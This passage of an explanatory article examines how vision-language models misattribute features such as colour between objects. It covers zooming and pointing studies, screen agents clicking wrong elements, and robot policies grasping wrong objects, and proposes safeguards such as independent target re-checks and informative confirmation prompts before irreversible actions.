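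A model can crop the right object and still misidentify it. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited a street photograph so that a woman held up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. DeepEyes, an earlier zooming model, enlarged the whole remote and still called it a smartphone. Given the same crop in a new conversation, it correctly answered "TV remote". In the first conversation, it had answered from what people usually hold up in that way.

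Lin and colleagues trained their own models on sets of pictures like these, giving extra reward for a correct answer when the model also answered the other versions correctly. A guess based on what is usual can be right for only one picture in the set. Their 9-billion-parameter model solved 63.3% of such sets at the highest image resolution it accepts, compared with 59.3% after more conventional training on the same data. It read the object correctly more often than a version trained on each picture separately, although it didn't zoom in on the object more often. This method could be adapted to misbinding by changing a neighbouring object's colour and leaving the target unchanged.

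Zooming is expensive as well. With images limited to one megapixel, the model used about 16,000 tokens for each set of three pictures and solved 46.9% of them. The model it was built from used about 4,000 tokens without zooming and solved 2.2%. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) proves that some of this cost is unavoidable when a model has to find every small object. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the model must view, on average, at least this share of the area where objects could be, at a scale large enough to recognise them:

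share ≥ 1 − 2δ

For 95% accuracy, δ is 0.05 and the model has to cover 90% of that area. This takes at least 10,500 tokens for a 12-megapixel photograph whose objects are recognisable only at full resolution, if each token covers a 32-by-32-pixel tile. Cropping spreads these tokens over several steps, but the model still has to process them all.

Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes points and boxes as part of its reasoning. The system was trained on many labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues caution that its advantage over other models could come partly from its data or architecture. The zooming studies don't isolate binding, since they mostly test whether a model can find and read something tiny. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) introduces a more suitable test, with questions about one object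 among many similar ones in natural scenes.

### Would the same remedy mean the same cause?

The pointing experiments come closest to serial attention in people. All the objects stay in view, the model selects the next location, and changing its attention changes the location it outputs. Pointing also works best when the coordinates come before the description. This order resembles the one in feature integration theory, where attention selects a location before features are bound.

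But researchers designed that order into the training examples, and people don't have to write down a location before they can see what is there. The model can also refer back to its written list, and the experiments don't show how much of its progress it tracks internally. The model may not have to work this way, since attention heads can retrieve several objects' locations in a single pass.

Improvement from isolating an object doesn't show what caused the errors, because isolation should help with almost any problem that other objects create, whether their codes interfered, their locations were blurred, or the model had lost track of which object the question meant. Some kinds of figure may also be harder for any system. On Budny and colleagues' odd-one-out task, models were more accurate on the kinds of figure that people also found easier (r = 0.75), even though people could take their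 time.

Serial processing clearly makes models more accurate in crowded artificial scenes, and some of the errors it removes are probably misbindings. Reduced interference is a plausible reason, since models that learn to point also give less attention to distractors. But search and counting tasks don't show where a wrong colour came from, and none of these studies traced individual colour errors before and after training. If pointing cures misbinding specifically, a model that learns to point should stop calling a red car white because the car next to it is white, but should still call silver cars white when there is no white car in the scene.

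## What happens when an agent acts on the wrong object?

Some VLMs operate computers or control robots. If such an agent attaches a colour to the wrong object, it may delete a file or pick up a bottle that the user wanted left alone.

### From instruction to click

Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the red folder in the second row". The first row of the window contains a red folder called Photos and a blue one called Music. The second row contains a blue folder called Taxes and a red one called Drafts, so the agent should delete Drafts.

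The agent first works out which folder the instruction describes. It then turns that description into a place on the screen, usually a pair of coordinates. This step is called grounding. The agent then clicks there and presses the delete key. One model may do all of this, or a planning model may write the description and pass it to a smaller grounding model.

Misbinding can happen when the agent describes the folders or when it grounds the description. The planner might assign the red of the neighboring folder to Taxes and write that Taxes is the one to delete. Or the planner might describe Drafts correctly, but the grounding model might then assign the red to Taxes when it locates where to click. Pressing the delete key involves no further binding, so the agent deletes whatever it has selected.

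Other errors can have the same result, so the deleted folder alone doesn't identify the cause.

| Error | Folder deleted | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbinding | Taxes | The agent gave Taxes the colour of Drafts | It also calls Taxes red when asked to describe it |
| Poor aim | Taxes, or none | The agent chose Drafts but clicked too far to the left | Its clicks tend to land just outside the target |
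| Ignored word | Photos | The agent looked for a red folder in any row | It still chooses Photos when "second" changes to "first", and when the rows change places |

Deleting Photos could also be a misbinding if the agent attached the location "second row" to the wrong red folder. Changing only the instruction helps separate these cases, because an agent that ignores a word will make the same choice whatever that word is.

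### Wrong clicks on screens

When screen agents miss their target, they usually click on another element. In *CONCLICK*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 161,640 predicted clicks from ten models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five screenshot datasets. They used a program that detects buttons, icons and text to sort the wrong clicks into clicks on another element and clicks on empty background. Clicks on another element made up 64% to 95% of the errors across the 50 combinations of model and dataset. For the median model, the share ranged from 74% to 89% depending on the dataset, compared with 23% to 39% for random clicks on the same screens.

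Ambiguous instructions explain few of these errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed 500 of the wrong-element clicks and judged that in 94% of them only the intended element matched the instruction.

In all 50 combinations, the largest group of errors was clicks on elements far from the target. If agents mainly swapped features between neighbours, most wrong clicks should land close to the target. However, "far" is defined broadly, as anywhere outside a box three times as wide and high as the target. If folders are separated by gaps wider than half a folder, even the middle of the next folder counts as far.

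The box is also a tiny part of the screen. For a 100 by 30 pixel button on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, the box covers 1.3% of the area. If 20% of the wrong clicks landed inside the box, most would still be outside it, but wrong clicks would be about 19 times as dense inside as outside. Zhang and colleagues found that errors were at least 2.7 times as dense near the target for every model, dataset and box size they tried.

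Proximity therefore matters, but swaps between neighbours probably explain only a minority of wrong clicks. Even some of the nearby errors may be poor aim. In the questions about rows of cars and cups, by contrast, most misbindings came from an adjacent object, but most of those rows had only three objects.

Different models also tended to choose the same wrong element. Among examples that at least two models got wrong, two or more chose the same distractor in 55% to 79% of cases, depending on the dataset. Models may have chosen these distractors because they shared features with the target, which would fit the interference account, but Zhang and colleagues didn't record which features the distractors shared. Models trained on similar data could also have learned the same tendencies, such as clicking the most prominent button.

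Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, tested more directly whether models confuse two elements. They wrote pairs of instructions for the same screen, such as one for the button to the left of "Save" and one for the button to its right. A model that confused left with right would click the wrong button. Across 19 models, 60% to 92% of clicks landed on neither element. When a click did land on one of the two, it was the correct one 82% to 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, nearest and farthest, and first and second in a list. The models did no better than chance when the choice depended on whether an element was inside or outside a panel, or visible or hidden.

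So the models usually interpreted the relation correctly but failed to locate either candidate. This doesn't conflict with the results from Zhang and colleagues, since a click that misses both candidates can still land on a third element.

### Robots that pick up the wrong thing

Robots' errors look more like partial matching. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In one simulated task, a policy called π0.5 had to pick up a named object placed among five distractors of other kinds. It failed to reach the right object in 18 of 100 trials. In 15 of those 18, it lifted a distractor that shared a salient cue with the target, such as its colour or shape. For example, when told to pick up a yellow lemon, it reached for a yellow bottle of lotion.

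This isn't strong evidence of misbinding, because the policy could have seen both objects correctly and acted on the word "yellow" alone. The list of possible cues was also broad, covering colour, shape, geometry and how an object can be handled, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many distractors shared a cue with the target. If half of them did, a policy that picked wrong objects at random would pick one that shared a cue in about nine of 18 cases.

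*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a scene in which a simulated robot has to pick up either a brown or a green bottle. Twelve policies succeeded in 47.8% of 1,200 trials. The scene's file name contains the words "attribute bind", but the scene can't show whether the robot binds colour to shape, because every candidate is a bottle and colour alone identifies the target. The instruction asks for brown or green at random, so a robot that always picked up the brown bottle would succeed about half the time.

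The breakdown of the 626 failures also needs careful reading, because it shows which objects moved at least five centimetres, not which ones the robot touched or chose first.

| What moved at least 5 cm | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Only the wrong bottle | 17.1% |
| Both bottles | 81.8% |
| Only the right bottle | 0.6% |
| Neither | 0.5% |

The second row would include trials in which the robot picked up the wrong bottle and then the right one, as well as trials in which it knocked one bottle aside on its way to the other. The wrong bottle also moved this far in 119 of the successful trials, which still counted as successes because the scoring rule only requires the right bottle to move further. Without those trials, the success rate would be 37.9%.

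Another ManipScope scene does require two features. The robot has to pick up an object of a particular colour and kind, such as a brown coffee box when there is also a bar of brown soap. In 35 trials with five policies and two general-purpose AI agents, the robot first touched the right object in 20, an object that matched only the colour in six, and one that matched only the kind in eight. In the remaining trial, it touched nothing firmly enough to count. We would expect these 14 half-matches from faulty binding, but also from a system that ignored one of the words. GPT-6 touched the right object first in all five of its trials.

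Li and colleagues then tested whether the instructions had any effect on which object the policies moved. They started ten policies from the same position several times, each time asking for a different object. On 68% of 1,000 starting positions, a policy moved the same object first whatever the instruction was. It followed every instruction on only 3.9% of positions, compared with 16% for a robot choosing at random. A GPT-6 agent followed every instruction on 44 of 50 positions, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

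The policies seem to have learned a habit from their training demonstrations, which always handled the red block first in the tasks with coloured blocks. When Li and colleagues asked for the blue block in those tasks, five of six policies never moved it first in 100 trials. Most wrong-object errors in ManipScope are therefore better explained by policies ignoring words in the instruction than by misbinding. But whether a policy ignores those words depends on its training. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on scenes where the instruction was needed to identify the target. When they changed the named object, the policy reached the new one about as often as the original (72% and 74%).

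### Why these errors are hard to notice

A robot may lift the wrong bottle without making any error in the movement itself. Its gripper closes, the bottle rises and nothing falls, so the robot will pass a check on its movement. Most of the 18 failures in InstructMove were correct movements performed on the wrong object.

Comparing the action with the agent's plan may not reveal the mistake either. Motus, one of the policies in ManipScope, predicts a short video of what will happen while it chooses its movements. Li and colleagues could identify the predicted target in 77 of 80 videos, and it always matched the object the robot later touched. In 46 of those 77 cases, that object was the wrong one.

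Written logs have a similar weakness. If the grounding model clicks on Taxes, the log may still contain "Deleted the red folder in the second row", because the planner wrote that description before the click. A check that a red folder exists in the second row would also have passed, since that folder, Drafts, was there. Such a check is useful when the requested object is missing. When Zhao and colleagues asked π0.5 for an object that wasn't in the scene, it reached for something in 99% of trials and lifted something in 66%.

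The agent may not notice its mistake. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,216 tests from the failures of screen agents. Each test replays an agent's steps up to its mistake, sometimes with up to five more steps, and then hands control to the agent being tested. GPT 5.1 recognised the mistake straight away in 33.9% of cases and Qwen3-VL-Plus in 65.4%. Newer models may do better. The tests also cover 11 kinds of error, so these figures don't show how often agents notice a wrong target in particular.

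None of these teams traces a real accident to misbinding. Zhang and colleagues give only hypothetical examples, warning that a wrong click could submit a payment, delete a file or send confidential information to the wrong person. Li and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation. Misbinding would also be hard to establish after an accident. An investigator would need the screenshot, the exact coordinates of the click and the element under them, and would then have to rule out that the agent had aimed poorly or ignored words in the instruction. Rerunning the agent with the neighbouring object in a different colour would help, but few ordinary logs are likely to contain enough information to do this. The lack of a traced case is therefore weak evidence about how often such errors happen.

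### How small error rates add up

An agent may take dozens of actions to finish one task. If each action has the same independent probability p of hitting the wrong object, the chance of at least one such error in n actions is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate per action | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
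| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | Over 99.9% |

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because some screens are much harder than others. Suppose that the average rate is still 1%, but every error occurs in one tenth of the tasks, where the rate is 10% per action. Only about 10% of 50-action tasks would then contain an error, instead of 39.5%, but nearly all of the tasks in the harder tenth would contain one, and usually more than one.

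Agents can also correct some errors if they notice them in time. In tests by Bu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-Plus completed the task in 55.1% of cases when it took over immediately after the mistake, but in only 33.5% when it took over five steps later. If agents recovered from wrong-object errors at those rates, the 39.5% chance of an error in 50 actions would fall to a 20% or 28% chance of an uncorrected error.

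Recovery doesn't help with irreversible actions. If five of the 50 actions are irreversible and the error rate is 1% per action, the chance of at least one irreversible error is 4.9%. A check that caught nine out of ten mistakes before those five actions would reduce this to about 0.5%, without slowing down the other 45. It therefore makes sense to concentrate the most demanding safeguards on these few steps.

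### Testing with the right distractors

A policy can often succeed at a task without identifying the target. In one ManipScope scene, the policies succeeded 77.0% of the time when they had to lift the smaller of two blocks. When Li and colleagues asked for the larger block instead, ten policies moved it first in 8 of 100 trials. A test should therefore change the requested object while keeping the scene the same.

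A test for misbinding in particular should use distractors that each share one feature with the target. The most revealing scene may be one without the target. Suppose an agent is told to delete the red folder in a window that contains only a red document and a blue folder. An agent that fails to bind the features may go ahead with the deletion, while one that binds them correctly should report that there is no red folder.

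Some agents will act on almost any request, so the test also needs a second window with nothing red in it. If the agent deleted the folder more often in the first window than in the second, that would show that the presence of red matters. The agent might still have correctly identified the folder as blue and chosen it as a partial match, so testers should also ask it to describe the object it chose. If it called the blue folder red, that would be much stronger evidence of misbinding than the click.

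### Checking the target again

Before an irreversible step, a second system could describe the selected object. It should not receive the first agent's description, which might lead it to repeat the same mistake. In the folder example, the second system would receive a screenshot of the area around the planned click and report "a blue folder called Taxes", and a program would compare that report with the instruction. The screenshot has to show enough of the window to confirm the folder's row as well as its colour.

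This works best if the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose the agent chooses the wrong object 2% of the time. If the checker accepts 2% of those wrong choices, 0.04% of actions will go wrong unnoticed. If the same distractors mislead the checker and it accepts half of the wrong choices, the figure is 1%. The shared distractors in ConClick suggest that a second, similar model may make many of the same mistakes.

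Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 4,292 examples that paired the correct element with a distractor two other models had chosen. They then had the trained model enlarge three parts of the screen, predict a click in each and choose among the candidates. It chose based on how probable each click seemed in the other views and how close it was to the other candidates. The table shows the results on screenshots of professional software, with the last column calculated from the other two.

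| Version | Correct | Wrong element | Background or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.71% | 33.84% | 11.45% |
| Trained against distractors | 66.03% | 30.30% | 3.67% |
| Trained, with a second look | 72.36% | 25.87% | 1.77% |

Although the training was designed to prevent clicks on the wrong element, about two thirds of its benefit on this test came from fewer clicks elsewhere. The second look removed more of the wrong-element errors, but about a quarter of all clicks still landed on the wrong element. Accuracy alone would overstate the improvement in safety, because a click on the background often does nothing.

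For robots, a separate system can choose the target and keep checking it. *FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) added an object detector and a VLM to OpenVLA, an open robot policy, to identify the target before the robot moves. During movement, the system checks whether the chosen object still fits the scene and the instruction. If it doesn't, the system searches for the target again. After a failed grasp, it keeps the same target and adjusts the movement. Average success in ten sets of altered tasks rose from 45.9% to 78.7%. When the instructions changed, success rose from zero to 87.2% in one group of scenes but only to 37.8% in another.

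Part of this gain comes from better grasping and placing, so it doesn't measure how many wrong targets the system prevented. A smaller test in ManipScope better isolates the choice of target. The test used ten starting positions in each of three scenes, and one policy followed every instruction from zero of the ten positions in each scene. When a VLM agent chose the target and the policy only carried out the movement, the counts rose to seven, six and three.

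### Identifiers and human approval

An agent can avoid some errors by using a stable identifier, such as a file path, instead of a description. Suppose it is asked to delete the red folder, which is Drafts. Once it has selected the path for Drafts, inaccurate clicks no longer matter, and the selection stays correct if the window scrolls or another folder moves into the same place. But the agent still has to choose the right path. If it mistakenly binds red to Taxes, it will select the path for Taxes and delete that folder instead.

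Jahin and Parvez tested visible identifiers by marking the two candidate elements on each screen. Accuracy rose from 30% to 87% for GPT-5 and from 10% to 52% for OS-Atlas, a model built for screen tasks. Because the marks narrowed the choice to two elements, random guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-5 could evidently tell the two apart once it had found them, but the OS-Atlas result could be little more than guessing. A working agent would have to mark every element, which would leave many more wrong choices.

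A confirmation prompt also has to show the user enough to notice a mistake. The question "Delete the red folder in the second row?" only repeats the instruction, so the user will naturally say yes. A useful prompt would take its information from the selected object and show the name Taxes, its path and a picture of the blue folder. People may stop reading these prompts if they appear before every click, which is another reason to reserve them for irreversible actions.
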